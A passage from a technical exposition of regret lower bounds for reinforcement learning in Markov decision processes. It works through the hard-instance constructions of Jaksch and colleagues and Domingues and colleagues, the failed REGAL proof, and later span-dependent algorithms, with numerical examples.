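The special repair can only shorten the time the machine spends broken, so E_a[N_broken] is at most E_unif[N_broken]. The reference value is easy to bound, because there the agent's choices have no influence on the machine at all. The machine breaks and recovers at the same rate, and it runs for nearly half the time under every algorithm. It falls slightly short of half because it starts broken. Jaksch and colleagues bound the shortfall by conditioning on the step at which the machine first starts. That takes D′ steps on average, and from then on the machine runs at least half the remaining time on average. Hence

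E_unif[N_run] ≥ T/2 − D′/2,

and E_unif[N_broken] is at most T/2 + D′/2. Combining the two bounds gives

E_a[reward] ≤ T/2 + D′/2 + εD′·E_a[N_a].

An agent that never tries the special repair earns a total reward of about T/2, and each attempt with the special repair adds at most εD′. As in the bandit proof, the next step is to upper-bound how often the agent uses a repair when that repair is the special one.

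That bound is Lemma 13 of Jaksch and colleagues. For any function f of the state sequence with values between 0 and B,

E_a[f] ≤ E_unif[f] + (B/2)·(ε/√δ)·√(2·E_unif[N_a]).

This is the transfer inequality from the previous section with the divergence substituted. The reference and the alternative differ only when the agent tries repair a, so the divergence between them is E_unif[N_a]·kl(δ, δ + ε), and a further lemma bounds the kl term by ε²/δ. The record of a run is now a list of states instead of the bandit's list of rewards. The states determine the rewards and, for a deterministic algorithm, the actions, so N_a is a function of the state sequence. A randomised algorithm is again a random choice among deterministic ones.

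Taking f = N_a and B = T gives

E_a[N_a] ≤ E_unif[N_a] + (T/2)·ε·√D′·√(2·E_unif[N_a]).

The proof then averages over all kA′ repairs. In the reference, the agent tries exactly one repair at each step the machine is broken, so the counts E_unif[N_a] add up to at most (T + D′)/2. The average repair gets about T/(2kA′) attempts. Leaving out terms that stay small when T is much larger than D′,

average of E_a[N_a] ≤ T/(2kA′) + (T/2)·ε·√(D′T/(kA′)).

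An informed agent earns ρ*T, which exceeds T/2 by εT/(4δ + 2ε), or about εD′T/4. Subtracting what the learning agent can earn leaves

average regret ≥ εD′T·(1/4 − 1/(2kA′) − (ε/2)·√(D′T/(kA′))),

again without the small terms. As in the bandit, the second term in the bracket is the allowance for luck, and the third is the allowance for learning. Jaksch and colleagues choose

ε = (1/5)·√(kA′/(TD′)),

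which makes the learning term 1/10. The condition T ≥ DSA keeps this ε below δ/20, so the special repair is never more than 5 per cent better than the others in relative terms. After bounding the small terms for S and A of at least 10, they conclude that the regret exceeds 0.015·√(D′kA′T).

### A hundred thousand steps with 25 repairs

Let S = 10, A = 11, D = 40 and T = 100,000. This gives five workshops with five repairs each, D′ = 10 steps, a crossing probability of δ = 0.1, and ε = 0.001. Of the 25 repairs, 24 work with probability 0.1 and one works with probability 0.101. The tree has a root and four children, so the diameter is 22, below the 40 that the theorem allows.

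Always using the special repair keeps the machine running 50.249 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the other repairs. An agent that never finds the special repair loses about 249 units of reward over the whole run.

In the reference MDP, the machine is broken for about 50,000 steps, so the agent tries each repair 2,000 times on average. After 2,000 attempts, the observed success rate of a repair has a standard error of about 0.0067, nearly seven times the gap the agent is trying to detect. Each attempt contributes at most ε²/δ = 0.00001 nats of divergence, so 2,000 attempts contribute at most 0.02 nats. By the transfer inequality, the agent then makes at most 10,000 extra attempts with the special repair, for a total of at most 12,000.

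Each of those attempts reduces the regret by at most εD′ = 0.01, so together they remove at most 120 of the 249. The small terms lower the bound by about 6 more, so the regret is at least about 123. The proof ends with simplifications that must hold for all admissible S, A, D and T at once, and these reduce the bound to 0.015·√(10 × 25 × 100,000) = 75.

### Why the diameter enters as a square root

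A larger diameter increases the regret from each wrong repair. As in the first section, that regret is the gap ε times the bias span. Talebi and Maillard (2018), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs*, calculate the span for this MDP as 1/(2δ + ε), or roughly D/8, so each wrong repair adds regret on the order of εD.

A large diameter also makes each attempt more informative, because a gap of given size is easier to detect when successes are rare, as the previous section showed for bandits with rare rewards. The divergence per attempt is on the order of ε²/δ, or equivalently ε²D.

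Jaksch and colleagues combine the two effects in a short argument in the conference version of their paper, where they set δ = 10/D. To find the special action reliably, an agent has to try each of about SA candidates some δ/ε² times, or 1/(ε²D) in order of magnitude. The hardest gap is the one for which all these attempts together use up the whole run:

SA/(ε²D) = T, so ε = √(SA/(DT)).

Until then the agent loses about εD on a constant fraction of its steps, so its regret is of order εDT = √(DSAT). If the diameter raised only the loss from a mistake and left the information per attempt at ε², the regret would be of order D√(SAT). If it raised only the information, the regret would be of order √(SAT/D).

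In the next table, S, A and T are the same as in the example, D quadruples twice, and ε comes from the formula of Jaksch and colleagues for each D.

| D | δ | ε | Cost of one wrong repair | Information per attempt (nats) | Loss if the agent never finds the special repair | Regret guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0000055 | 249 | 75 |
| 160 | 0.025 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.0000051 | 495 | 150 |
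| 640 | 0.00625 | 0.00025 | 0.020 | 0.0000049 | 980 | 300 |

When D quadruples, the hardest gap halves. The information per attempt barely changes, so the special repair is as hard to find as before. But each wrong repair adds twice as much regret, so the lower bound on regret doubles.

Talebi and Maillard's analysis explains the square root in another way. Each repair leads to one of two next states. Their values differ by about D/8, and the better one comes up with probability only about 4/D. The variance of the next-state value is therefore about D/16, and its standard deviation grows like √D. In the example, the span is 5.0, the variance is 2.2 and the standard deviation is 1.5. Regret in a bandit scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, and Talebi and Maillard show that the lower bound can be restated in the same form, as order √(V·SAT), where V is the largest variance of next-state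 value over all state-action pairs.

In other MDPs this variance can be small even when the span is large. Talebi and Maillard calculate both for a version of RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which the agent swims against a current along a chain of states. When the chain grows from 6 to 100 states, the span rises from 6.3 to 140.6, but the largest variance stays at about 0.63. A large diameter therefore does not by itself make an MDP hard. The hard family has both the largest span that the diameter allows and a large variance.

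The span is about D/8 for every MDP in the family, so the construction also proves a lower bound of order √(sp·SAT). Boone and Zhang state the target for their algorithm in this form.

### The constant in the theorem

The theorem gives a regret lower bound of 0.015·√(DSAT), but the printed proof ends with 0.015·√(D′kA′T), which is about a quarter as large. D′ is a quarter of D, k is about half of S, and A′ is a little under half of A, so D′kA′ is about a sixteenth of DSA. The printed proof therefore establishes roughly 0.0036·√(DSAT). The dependence on D, S, A and T is the same, but the lower bound of 671 quoted in the first section, for S = A = 10, D = 20 and a million steps, becomes 150.

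In the example with 25 repairs, the theorem's formula gives a regret lower bound of 315, but the proof gives only 75. No argument could prove 315 at the gap the proof uses, because an agent that always chooses ordinary repairs loses only about 249 at that gap.

A slightly more careful version of the same proof does reach 315 at a larger gap. The first step of the proof credits each attempt with the special repair with up to εD′ additional steps of running time. But the machine is always either running or broken, so N_run + N_broken = T. Substituting T − E_a[N_run] for E_a[N_broken] in the first inequality gives

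E_a[N_run] ≤ T/2 + (εD′/2)·E_a[N_a],

which is half the credit, and the D′/2 term disappears too. With this change alone, the guarantee at ε = 0.001 rises from 123 to 189. If we also use the exact divergence in place of ε²/δ and raise the gap to 0.0032, the guarantee is about 377. So the theorem's figure is correct for this example, although the printed proof does not establish it.

### UCRL2 and the remaining gap

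Jaksch and colleagues analyse UCRL2 to show how close an algorithm can come to the lower bound. UCRL2 follows the best policy for the most favourable MDP consistent with its data. The agent has little regret if that policy does as well as predicted, and otherwise it collects data about the actions it misjudged.

The algorithm keeps a visit count N for every state-action pair, along with the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state. Let p be the probability of failure that the user accepts. At step t, an MDP counts as plausible if at every pair its mean reward lies within

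√(7·ln(2SAt/p)/(2N))

of the observed average, and its transition probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most

√(14·S·ln(2At/p)/N),

adding up the absolute differences over all next states. With probability at least 1 − p/(15t⁶), the true MDP is in this set at step t.

UCRL2 plans by extended value iteration. Ordinary value iteration computes the best total reward an agent can collect in one step, then in two steps, and so on. The extended version also chooses the transition probabilities within the allowed margin. The best choice is easy to compute, because it moves as much probability as the margin allows to the state with the highest current value and takes it from the states with the lowest. UCRL2 follows the resulting policy until the visits to some state-action pair have doubled, then plans again. It plans at most SA·log₂(8T/(SA)) times in T steps, which is about 1,400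 times in the example.

With probability at least 1 − p, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34·DS·√(AT·ln(T/p))

for every T above 1. The main part of the proof compares the optimistic prediction with what happens in the true MDP. Whenever the agent visits a pair, its prediction is off by at most the error in the transition probabilities, which is of order √(S/N), times the range of the optimistic state values. That range is at most D, because the plausible set contains the true MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other in D steps on average. So each visit costs at most about D·√(S/N). As N grows, the sum of 1/√N over the visits to one pair is of order √N, and over all pairs the sum is at most of order √(SAT). The product D·√S·√(SAT) is DS√(AT).

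The factor of √(DS) between this upper bound and the lower bound is 20 in the example, but the constants add far more to the gap. With p = 0.05, the upper bound is about 54 million, while the lower-bound proof guarantees a regret of at least 75. The upper bound is so large because UCRL2's confidence margins are wide. After 2,000 attempts at a repair that works one time in ten, its confidence set still includes a success probability of about 65 per cent.

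The factor √S arises because the margin for the transition probabilities has to cover all S next-state probabilities at once, whereas in the hard family the agent needs to learn only one number for each repair. The factor √D arises because the analysis multiplies every error in the probabilities by the full range D, whereas the value of the next state in the hard family has a standard deviation of order √D.

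A finer analysis reduces both losses. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2019), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, give each next-state probability its own margin, which is narrower when the variance is small. They prove a regret bound of Õ(√(DΓSAT)) for long runs, where Γ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. In the tree of workshops, no action leads to more than two states, so their algorithm matches the lower bound on that family up to constants and logarithms once T is large enough. The extra √Γ matters only for MDPs whose actions can lead to many states.

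Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right exponents for both S and D, so that a better algorithm or analysis would remove the whole extra factor √(DS) from the upper bound. For the dependence on S, they pointed to Delayed Q-learning, whose sample complexity grows only in proportion to SA, although it depends worse on the required accuracy. In 2016, Osband and Van Roy conjectured more precisely that some algorithm has regret Õ(√(DSAT)) with high probability on every MDP. Boone and Zhang have since confirmed the exponents with an algorithm whose regret for long runs is at most √(sp·SAT), and therefore at most √(DSAT), up to logarithmic factors.

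## A claimed bound linear in the diameter, and why its proof failed

Jaksch and colleagues left open whether regret must grow linearly with the diameter or only with its square root. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012; first presented in 2009) appeared to answer a closely related question in favour of linear growth. For lack of space, the paper only sketched the proof, and the sketch has a gap that cannot be closed because the claim is false.

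### The one-way diameter

Bartlett and Tewari's one-way diameter D_ow is based only on travel to the state with the highest bias, which is the best state to start from. Each other state has a smallest average number of steps in which a policy can reach that best state, and D_ow is the largest of these averages. The sturdy machine of the first section, which rarely breaks, has a diameter of 1,000 but a one-way diameter of 5.

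The one-way diameter D_ow always lies between the bias span and the diameter. The first section's argument that the span is at most the diameter uses only the trip from the worst state to the best, so it also shows that the span is at most D_ow. Both gaps can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that in one state the agent receives a reward of 0.99 each step and has a 1 per cent chance each step of moving to a second state, where it receives a reward of 1 each step forever. The span is 1, D_ow is 100, and the diameter is infinite because the agent can never go back.

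The algorithm REGAL keeps a set of plausible MDPs, as UCRL2 does, but penalises optimism. It plans for the MDP with the highest value of ρ* − C·span, where C sets the strength of the penalty. With the right C its regret is of order span·S√(AT), and therefore at most of order D_ow·S√(AT). The lower bound was meant to show that only the factor √S was open to improvement. It asserts that there is a universal constant c₀ such that for any S, A, d and any algorithm, some MDP with D_ow ≤ d causes regret of at least

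c₀·d·√(SAT) for every T > SA.

The claimed bound can't hold for short runs. At T = 2SA it gives a regret of c₀·d·T/√2, which exceeds T once d > √2/c₀, even though no agent can lose more than one unit per step. Requiring T ≥ d²SA would remove this contradiction, much as Jaksch and colleagues require T ≥ DSA, but the repaired claim still needs checking.

### The sketched argument

The hard family again has a machine that earns reward 1 while running and 0 while broken, but the agent's choice now matters only while the machine runs. A running machine breaks with probability δ under an ordinary maintenance routine and δ − ε under a special one. Every action repairs a broken machine with probability α. The one-way diameter is the average repair time, 1/α, and the diameter is 1/δ if breakdowns are rarer than repairs. As before, a tree joins S/2 copies, and only one copy has a special routine.

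The sketch then runs as follows.

- To tell whether a routine is special, the agent needs about cδ/ε² trials of it, for some constant c, or cSAδ/ε² trials for all the routines.
- An ordinary routine lowers the average reward by more than ε/(4α) per step.
- If δ is much smaller than α, the machine is nearly always running, so the number of trials is close to the number of steps.

Multiplying trials by loss gives a regret of cSAδ/(4αε). With ε = δ√(SA/T) and δ = α², this becomes (c/4)·D_ow·√(SAT), which is the claim.

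In 2010, Jaksch and colleagues pointed out that D_ow = √D in this example, so the claimed bound has the same size as their own √(DSAT) and looked compatible with it. Their theorem does not support a bound of that size for a machine that rarely breaks, because it concerns a different family, in which the machine is broken about half the time and D_ow is of the same order as D.

### Leaving both probabilities free

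Osband and Van Roy tried to complete the argument with the standard method from the bandit section, and kept α and δ as free parameters in case some other choice worked. They considered a single machine with A routines and assumed α ≥ δ. They describe their version as more explicit than the sketch, but not fully rigorous.

Let θ = α/(α + δ) be the share of steps for which the machine runs under ordinary routines. An uninformed agent loses at least θT·ε/(4α)·(1 − 1/A). It chooses a routine only while the machine runs, so in the reference MDP the average routine gets about θT/A trials, each worth at most ε²/δ nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives

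regret ≥ θT·ε/(4α)·(1 − 1/A − ε·√(θT/(2δA))).

Setting ε = √(δA/(8θT)) makes the last term ¼, and the bound becomes

regret ≥ (1/(32√2))·(√(δθ)/α)·√(AT).

Everything now depends on the factor √(δθ)/α. Since D_ow = 1/α, it equals

√(D_ow · δ/(α + δ)).

The fraction δ/(α + δ) is the share of steps for which the machine is broken. It is less than 1, so the factor is below √D_ow for every δ. The next table shows the factor for a repair probability of 0.1, where D_ow is 10 and √D_ow is about 3.2.

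| Breakdown probability δ | Diameter | Share of steps broken | Factor in front of √(AT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 33% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9% | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.31 |

The sketch uses δ = α² = 0.01, and the claimed factor is 10. At that value the standard method gives a factor below 1 that does not grow with D_ow, because the machine is broken only 9 per cent of the time and a better routine can save little.

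Letting the machine break more often than it recovers doesn't help either. A running machine is worth 1/(α + δ) more than a broken one, which is less than D_ow/2 once δ exceeds α. If we use this exact value instead of the estimate 1/(4α), the factor peaks at about 0.38·√D_ow, when δ = α/2.

### Counting on one clock

This calculation shows that the standard method can't prove the claim, but it does not identify a wrong step in the sketch. Osband and Van Roy's intuitive explanation is that the sketch counts some of the regret twice.

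A breakdown can reduce future reward by as much as D_ow, but only because about D_ow steps without reward follow it. We can correctly account for this loss either by counting each step's own shortfall, which is never more than 1, or by assigning the whole future loss to the choice that caused it and counting no loss for the recovery steps. Suppose a breakdown loses 10 units of reward because the repair takes 10 steps. A run of 1,000 steps has room for fewer than 100 breakdowns, so they lose less than 1,000 units in total. Wrongly counting a loss of 10 at every step would give 10,000.

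With the parameters that Bartlett and Tewari chose, this overlap is a minor part of the problem. The machine is broken for only 9 per cent of the steps when α = 0.1, so counting those steps twice adds about a tenth. The larger error is in the number of trials. The proof requires cSAδ/ε² trials, which becomes cT/δ when ε = δ√(SA/T), but the run lasts only T steps.

For S = A = 10 and T = 100,000, the gap ε is about 0.0003. Collecting one nat of evidence about each of the 50 routines would take around ten million steps, a hundred times the length of the run, and the sketch counts regret over all of those steps. Over the actual run, an agent that never uses the special routine loses only about 262 units, whereas D_ow·√(SAT) is about 31,600. In general, an agent that never learns loses about √(SAT)/D_ow in this family, plus a one-time loss of at most D_ow if the machine starts broken, so no proof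 could establish the claimed bound with these parameters.

Both errors come from multiplying a loss per mistake by more mistakes than can occur in the run. If the loss is an average per step, the multiplier has to be a number of steps, which is at most T. If it is the full future loss from one choice, the multiplier has to be the number of times the agent gets to make that choice.

The ceiling from the earlier worked examples is the regret, at the chosen gap, of an agent that ignores its observations. No valid proof of this kind can guarantee more regret than that, so comparing a proof's guarantee with the ceiling is a quick test. The two-state proof of Jaksch and colleagues passes, since it guarantees a regret of 75 and the ceiling is 249.

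### Algorithms that beat the claimed bound

A claim can be true even if its proof fails. Osband and Van Roy suggested treating this one as a conjecture, and conjectured themselves that it was false. Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, settled it with an algorithm called EBF. Given a number H that is at least the span, its regret is at most

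490·√(H·SAT·L),

with high probability, where L is a logarithmic factor. The theorem assumes a weakly communicating MDP, S, A and H of at least 20, and a T above some polynomial in S, A and H.

The span is at most D_ow, so an agent facing any MDP with D_ow ≤ d can run EBF with H = d. Its regret is then of order √(d·SAT), which for large d contradicts the claimed lower bound of order d·√(SAT). The constant in EBF's regret bound is 490, so if c₀ were 0.015, as in the theorem of Jaksch and colleagues, the contradiction would appear only for d above a billion. The claim still fails, because a universal constant has to work for every d.

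Regret grows like the square root of the span because the variance of next-state values adds up slowly over a run. Shift the biases h so that the smallest is 0. When the agent takes an optimal action in state s, the Poisson equation puts the expected bias of the next state within 1 of h(s). The variance of that bias is therefore at most

E[h(next state)²] − h(s)² + 2·span.

Over a whole run the squared biases cancel from one step to the next, and the total variance is at most 2·span·T + span². Regret linear in the span would need a variance of about span² at every step, and the run has no room for that, because the agent has to climb back after every large fall before it can fall again. This is a rigorous version of the objection about double counting. (Wrong actions add to the variance too, but only in proportion to the regret they cause.)

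EBF exploits this by estimating differences in bias. If an agent behaves nearly optimally between a visit to s and its next arrival at s′, the reward it collects on the way, minus ρ* per step, averages h(s) − h(s′). The algorithm discards plausible MDPs that conflict with these estimates. Zhang and Ji say that the resulting optimisation problem is hard to solve, and they give no efficient method.

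The agent also has to be given H. Without it, Zhang and Ji guarantee only √(DSAT) up to logarithms, for MDPs with a finite diameter. In the family of Bartlett and Tewari, D = D_ow², so this guarantee is of order D_ow·√(SAT), the same order as the claimed lower bound. After 2019 the claim could therefore still have been true for agents that don't know the span.

There was some reason to expect that. *REGAL* also contains a version of the algorithm that needs no knowledge of the span and guesses the length of each planning period by repeated doubling. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, reported a major flaw in the part of its proof that deals with the doubling. They thought the flaw might mean that an agent's regret can scale with the span only if the agent knows the span in advance.

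Boone and Zhang showed in 2024 that an agent can achieve regret of order √(span·SAT), up to logarithms and a lower-order term, without knowing the span. Their algorithm, PMEVI-DT, assumes that the span is at most T^(1/5), so the guarantee holds once T exceeds the fifth power of the span, which is 100,000 steps for a span of 10. The lower-order term grows like T^(9/20). Because 9/20 is so close to ½, this term stays large for a very long time, which explains the very large threshold quoted in the first section. The theorem assumes a weakly communicating MDP and some mild conditions on the confidence sets, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. In simulations on a five-state RiverSwim, it did almost exactly as well as the older algorithms it modifies. Boone and Zhang attribute this to most of the regret arising early, before the agent has any useful information about the biases.

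### What knowing the span is worth

An agent that knows the span is small can rule out a high-reward state that takes a very long time to reach, because such a state would make the span large. An optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 doesn't use a bound on the span, so it assumes that any state it hasn't seen might have high reward and might be reachable with some small probability. Fruit and colleagues ran UCRL2 on a standard taxi simulation in which 100 of the 500 states can never occur, and its regret grew linearly because it kept trying to reach them. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the span argument in SCAL, an efficient algorithm that requires a bound on the span as an input.

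The agent can't get that bound by estimating the span first. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, proved that no function of S, A and the span limits the number of samples this takes, even with a simulator. In their example, which has three states and two actions, a reward R is close to ½. If R is just below ½, the best policy goes to a state that is easy to reach, and the span is ½. If R is just above ½, the best policy goes to a state that takes 1/p steps to reach, and the span is R(1 + p)/p, or about 500 for p = 0.001. The agent has to find out whether R is above or below ½, which can take arbitrarily many samples. The diameter is easier to estimate, since about D² samples per state-action pair, times S and logarithmic factors, are enough to get within a factor of 4.

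Zamir and colleagues worked out in 2026 how much the missing knowledge costs. Their algorithm, FOCUS, caps the range of its estimated state values at a number H. With H set to twice the span, its regret is of order

√(Var·SA) + Γ·span·SA,

up to logarithms. Var adds up the variance of next-state values over the steps the agent actually takes, and Γ is the same count of possible next states as in the previous section. Var is at most of order span·T, by the kind of cancellation described above, so the worst case is again √(span·SAT). In a deterministic MDP Var is zero, and the regret hardly grows with T.

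An agent that doesn't know the span can set the cap to H = √(T/(S³A)) instead. This works once H is at least as large as the span, so T must be at least span²·S³A. For the machine of the first section, this raises the threshold from 53 steps to about 178, before constants and logarithms.

All the guarantees in the next table assume a weakly communicating MDP.

| Algorithm | Regret in long runs | Needs a bound on the span | Run length needed for √(span·SAT) | Efficient |
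|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGAL.C | span·S√(AT) | Yes | Not reached | No |
| SCAL | span·S√(AT) | Yes | Not reached | Yes |
| EBF | √(span·SAT) | Yes | Polynomial, growing like span⁶ | No |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span·SAT) | No | span¹⁰·S⁴⁰A²⁰ | Yes |
| FOCUS | √(span·SAT) | Yes | span·S³A | Yes |
| FOCUS | √(span·SAT) | No | span²·S³A | Yes |

Zamir and colleagues also proved that the squared span is unavoidable for an agent without prior knowledge. Their proof uses two MDPs with two states each. In state 1 the agent can stay for a reward of ½ or try to leave, which gives a reward of 0 and succeeds with probability 1/B. State 2 gives a reward of 1. In one MDP the agent can remain in state 2 forever, and the span is B. In the other it immediately returns to state 1, so leaving is not worthwhile, and the span is ½. The two MDPs are identical until the agent reaches state 2.

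With B = 10,000 and a million steps, an agent that never leaves state 1 loses 500,000 in the first MDP. To halve that loss, it has to reach state 2 with probability about one half, so it must be prepared to make some 7,000 attempts. In the second MDP, an agent following the same plan makes about 5,000 attempts on average and loses ½ on each, so it loses about 2,500 on a search that could not have increased its reward. An agent that knows the span is at most ½ stays in state 1 there and loses nothing.

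The general theorem follows by making B somewhat larger than √T. An agent whose extra regret grew more slowly than span² would have to search for state 2 in the first MDP, and that search would add more regret in the second MDP than the agent's guarantee allows. Knowing the span does not remove the threshold altogether, because for any algorithm and any D of at least 4·⌈log_A S⌉, some MDP with diameter at most D causes regret of at least T/4 for every T up to DSA/32.

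Fruit and colleagues had used a similar pair of cases to prove a result about logarithmic regret. In their example, one action leads to a better state with an unknown probability ε, which may be zero. If ε is zero, the diameter is infinite and every attempt is wasted, so an agent with logarithmic regret can make only about ln T attempts. If ε is positive, reaching the better state takes about 1/ε attempts, so the same agent will usually miss it until T is exponentially large in 1/ε. Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can have logarithmic regret in the first case and also learn in polynomial time in the second.

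The penalty for not knowing the span comes from having to earn reward while exploring. Zamir and colleagues note that with a simulator, recent algorithms need no more samples when the span is unknown than when it is known.

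## Episodes in which the right moment to act is hidden

The reset at the end of each episode limits the reward lost through a single mistake to H. But when transition probabilities may change with the stage, an action can be better than the others at step 12 and no better at steps 11 and 13, so the agent has to learn when to act as well as what to do. Domingues and colleagues built a hard family around this problem and used it to prove the √(H³SAK) lower bound. They designed the family for a theorem about how many episodes an agent needs to identify a good policy, then reused it for the regret bound.

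### One coin flip per episode

Each episode starts in a waiting state. One action keeps the agent there, and all the others send it into a tree. The agent must leave the waiting state by stage W. The tree has S − 3 states in d levels, with A branches below every state except those at the bottom. Moves in the tree always succeed, so the agent reaches a leaf of its choice exactly d steps after it leaves the waiting state. At the leaf it takes one action, which leads to a good state or a bad state with probability ½ each. Both are absorbing, so the agent stays there until the episode ends. Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1 per step. In the repairable machine example, the agent gets one attempt at a repair per episode, and the result stands until the reset.

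The special action leads to the good state with probability ½ + ε only if the agent takes it at one particular leaf and stage. At any other stage, the same action at that leaf leads there with probability ½. The agent therefore has to find the right triple of stage, leaf and action. With L leaves and W possible departure times, there are n = WLA triples, which is of order HSA when W is proportional to H.

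Each episode tests one triple with a single coin flip, and the other steps give the agent no information. The MDP therefore behaves like a bandit with n arms and K pulls. The bound holds even for an agent that knows the full family of MDPs but not which triple is special.

The good state gives reward only from stage W + d + 1, when even the latest agent has left the tree. Every agent then has the same G = H − W − d steps in which it can earn reward, so waiting loses nothing. If the good state gave reward from the moment of arrival, then with the gap used in the example below, the special action would add about a third of a unit of reward per episode, but each step of waiting would lose half a unit. The best policy would be to leave at once, so the later stages would not matter and the family would fail.

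(The printed formula for the waiting state lets the agent stay one stage longer than the proof counts. An agent that did so would reach its leaf too late for the special action and would miss a paid step, so the bound still holds.)

### The proof

Write E_j for expectations in the MDP where triple j is special, and N_j for the number of episodes in which the agent plays triple j. The agent passes through exactly one leaf per episode, so it ends up in the good state with probability ½, plus ε times the probability that it plays the special triple. The optimal policy always plays that triple and earns G(½ + ε) per episode. Subtracting gives

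regret in MDP j = Gε·(K − E_j[N_j]).

This is the bandit formula with K in place of T and a factor G in front, so the rest of the proof follows the bandit one.

In the reference MDP every leaf action is a fair coin flip. The reference and MDP j have the same transition probabilities everywhere except at triple j. The divergence decomposition, with a separate visit count for each stage, therefore has only one non-zero term:

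KL(P_0, P_j) = E_0[N_j]·kl(½, ½ + ε) ≤ 4ε²·E_0[N_j].

The transfer inequality turns this into

E_j[N_j] ≤ E_0[N_j] + Kε·√(2·E_0[N_j]).

Under the reference the agent plays exactly one triple per episode, so the n expected counts add up to K. Averaging over the n MDPs, as in the bandit proof, gives

average regret ≥ GεK·(1 − 1/n − ε·√(2K/n)).

The right side is largest at

ε = (1 − 1/n)/(2√2) · √(n/K), where it equals (1 − 1/n)²/(4√2) · G·√(nK).

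Domingues and colleagues then set W = H/3. They assume that the tree is shallow enough for d ≤ H/3, which leaves at least H/3 paid steps. At least a quarter of the states are leaves, so n is at least HSA/12. Their Theorem 9 follows: for K ≥ HSA, some MDP in the family causes regret of at least

√(H³SAK)/(48√6).

The condition on K keeps ε at ¼ or below, as the divergence bound requires.

Equation 12 of the paper, which states the optimised bound, omits the square from the factor (1 − 1/n)², and the published version of 2021 repeats the error. The theorem's constant is still correct, because the derivation allows for a factor of ½ at this step and so needs only (1 − 1/n)² ≥ ½, which holds for n ≥ 4. The assumptions S ≥ 6, A ≥ 2 and H ≥ 3d imply that the tree has at least two levels and the episode at least six steps, so n is at least 8.

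The tree is full only for certain values of S. For other values, Domingues and colleagues build a balanced tree from about half of the states, extend each shorter branch by one state so that all leaves are at the same depth, and merge the remaining states into the absorbing states. At least (S − 3)/8 states are then leaves, which changes only the constant in the bound. When the state space is too large for the tree to fit into the episode, the bound has a different form.

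### A hundred thousand episodes with 160 candidates

Let H = 30, A = 2, S = 18 and K = 100,000. The tree has 15 states in four levels, and 8 of them are leaves. With W = 10, there are 10 × 8 × 2 = 160 triples of step, leaf and action, and 16 steps that can give reward. The lower bound is largest at a gap of ε ≈ 0.014.

An agent that always plays the special triple earns 8.22 per episode on average, and any other choice earns 8. An agent therefore loses about 0.22 on average in each episode where it misses the special triple, which adds up to about 22,300 over the whole run if it ignores what it observes.

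In the reference MDP the average triple gets 625 plays, after which its observed success rate has a standard error of 0.02, which is larger than the gap. The divergence is at most 0.49 nats, so on average over the family the agent plays the special triple in at most about 50,300 of the 100,000 episodes. The regret is therefore at least 0.2249 × 49,700, or about 11,200, which is half the uninformed agent's regret.

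The theorem's stated constant gives only about 2,650 for the same numbers, because it has to cover the worst case of each quantity. It is based on 10 rewarded steps, 4.5 leaves and (1 − 1/n)² = ½, instead of the example's 16, 8 and 0.99. These differences account for the factor of 4.2.

The next table varies W and keeps everything else fixed.

| Possible departure times W | Triples n | Paid steps G | Best gap ε | Regret, at least |
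|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 24 | 0.006 | 7,100 |
| 5 | 80 | 21 | 0.010 | 10,200 |
| 10 | 160 | 16 | 0.014 | 11,200 |
| 20 | 320 | 6 | 0.020 | 6,000 |

A longer window gives the agent more triples to search, which raises the bound in proportion to √W, but it leaves fewer steps in which success yields reward. The product G·√W peaks at W = (H − d)/3, about 8.7 here, so a window of a third of the episode is close to the best choice.

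### What the hidden stage adds

When the transition probabilities may not change with the stage, Domingues and colleagues adapt the family by removing the waiting state. The agent starts at the root of the tree and always reaches its leaf at the same stage, so it has no moment to choose, and only LA pairs of leaf and action remain. The good state can give reward as soon as the agent enters it, which raises the number of rewarded steps to H − d. The same proof then gives a bound of order √(H²SAK).

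This agrees with a rough translation of Jaksch and colleagues' √(DSAT) bound for runs without resets, obtained by replacing D with H and T with HK. Domingues and colleagues knew of no earlier rigorous proof of the translated bound.

In the example, removing the waiting state leaves 17 states, 16 pairs and 26 rewarded steps, and the lower bound on regret falls from about 11,200 to about 5,100. With episodes four times as long, the bound is about 107,000 with the waiting state and 22,800 without it, so the ratio grows from 2.2 to 4.7. The ratio grows like √H because the hidden stage multiplies the number of candidates by W. Each candidate then gets fewer tests, so a gap about √W times as large goes undetected for the same number of episodes, and each miss adds more regret.

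An MDP with changing transitions can also be written as one with fixed transitions and HS states, by treating each pair of state and stage as a separate state. Domingues and colleagues use this to carry over algorithms designed for fixed transitions. Substituting HS for S in √(H²SAK) gives √(H³SAK), but this does not prove the lower bound. MDPs written this way have a layered form, in which the agent moves from one stage's states to the next stage's, and they could have been easier than other MDPs with HS states. The waiting-state family proves that they are not.

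### The sketch from 2018

Jin and colleagues had stated the √(H³SAK) bound two years earlier but only outlined a proof. They start from the two-state machine of Jaksch and colleagues and reset it every H steps. They set the crossing probability δ to order 1/H, so an episode is just long enough for the machine to settle into its long-run proportions of running and broken time. The argument for runs without resets then gives regret of order √(HT) for two states and two actions.

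The next construction lets the special repair differ from stage to stage, so the agent faces H separate problems. Telling δ from δ + ε takes about δ/ε² attempts, and the agent makes only about T/H attempts at each stage. The hardest gap ε is therefore of order √(δH/T). Each wrong repair adds about ε/δ to the regret, so T of them add about √(HT/δ), which is of order H√T since δ is of order 1/H.

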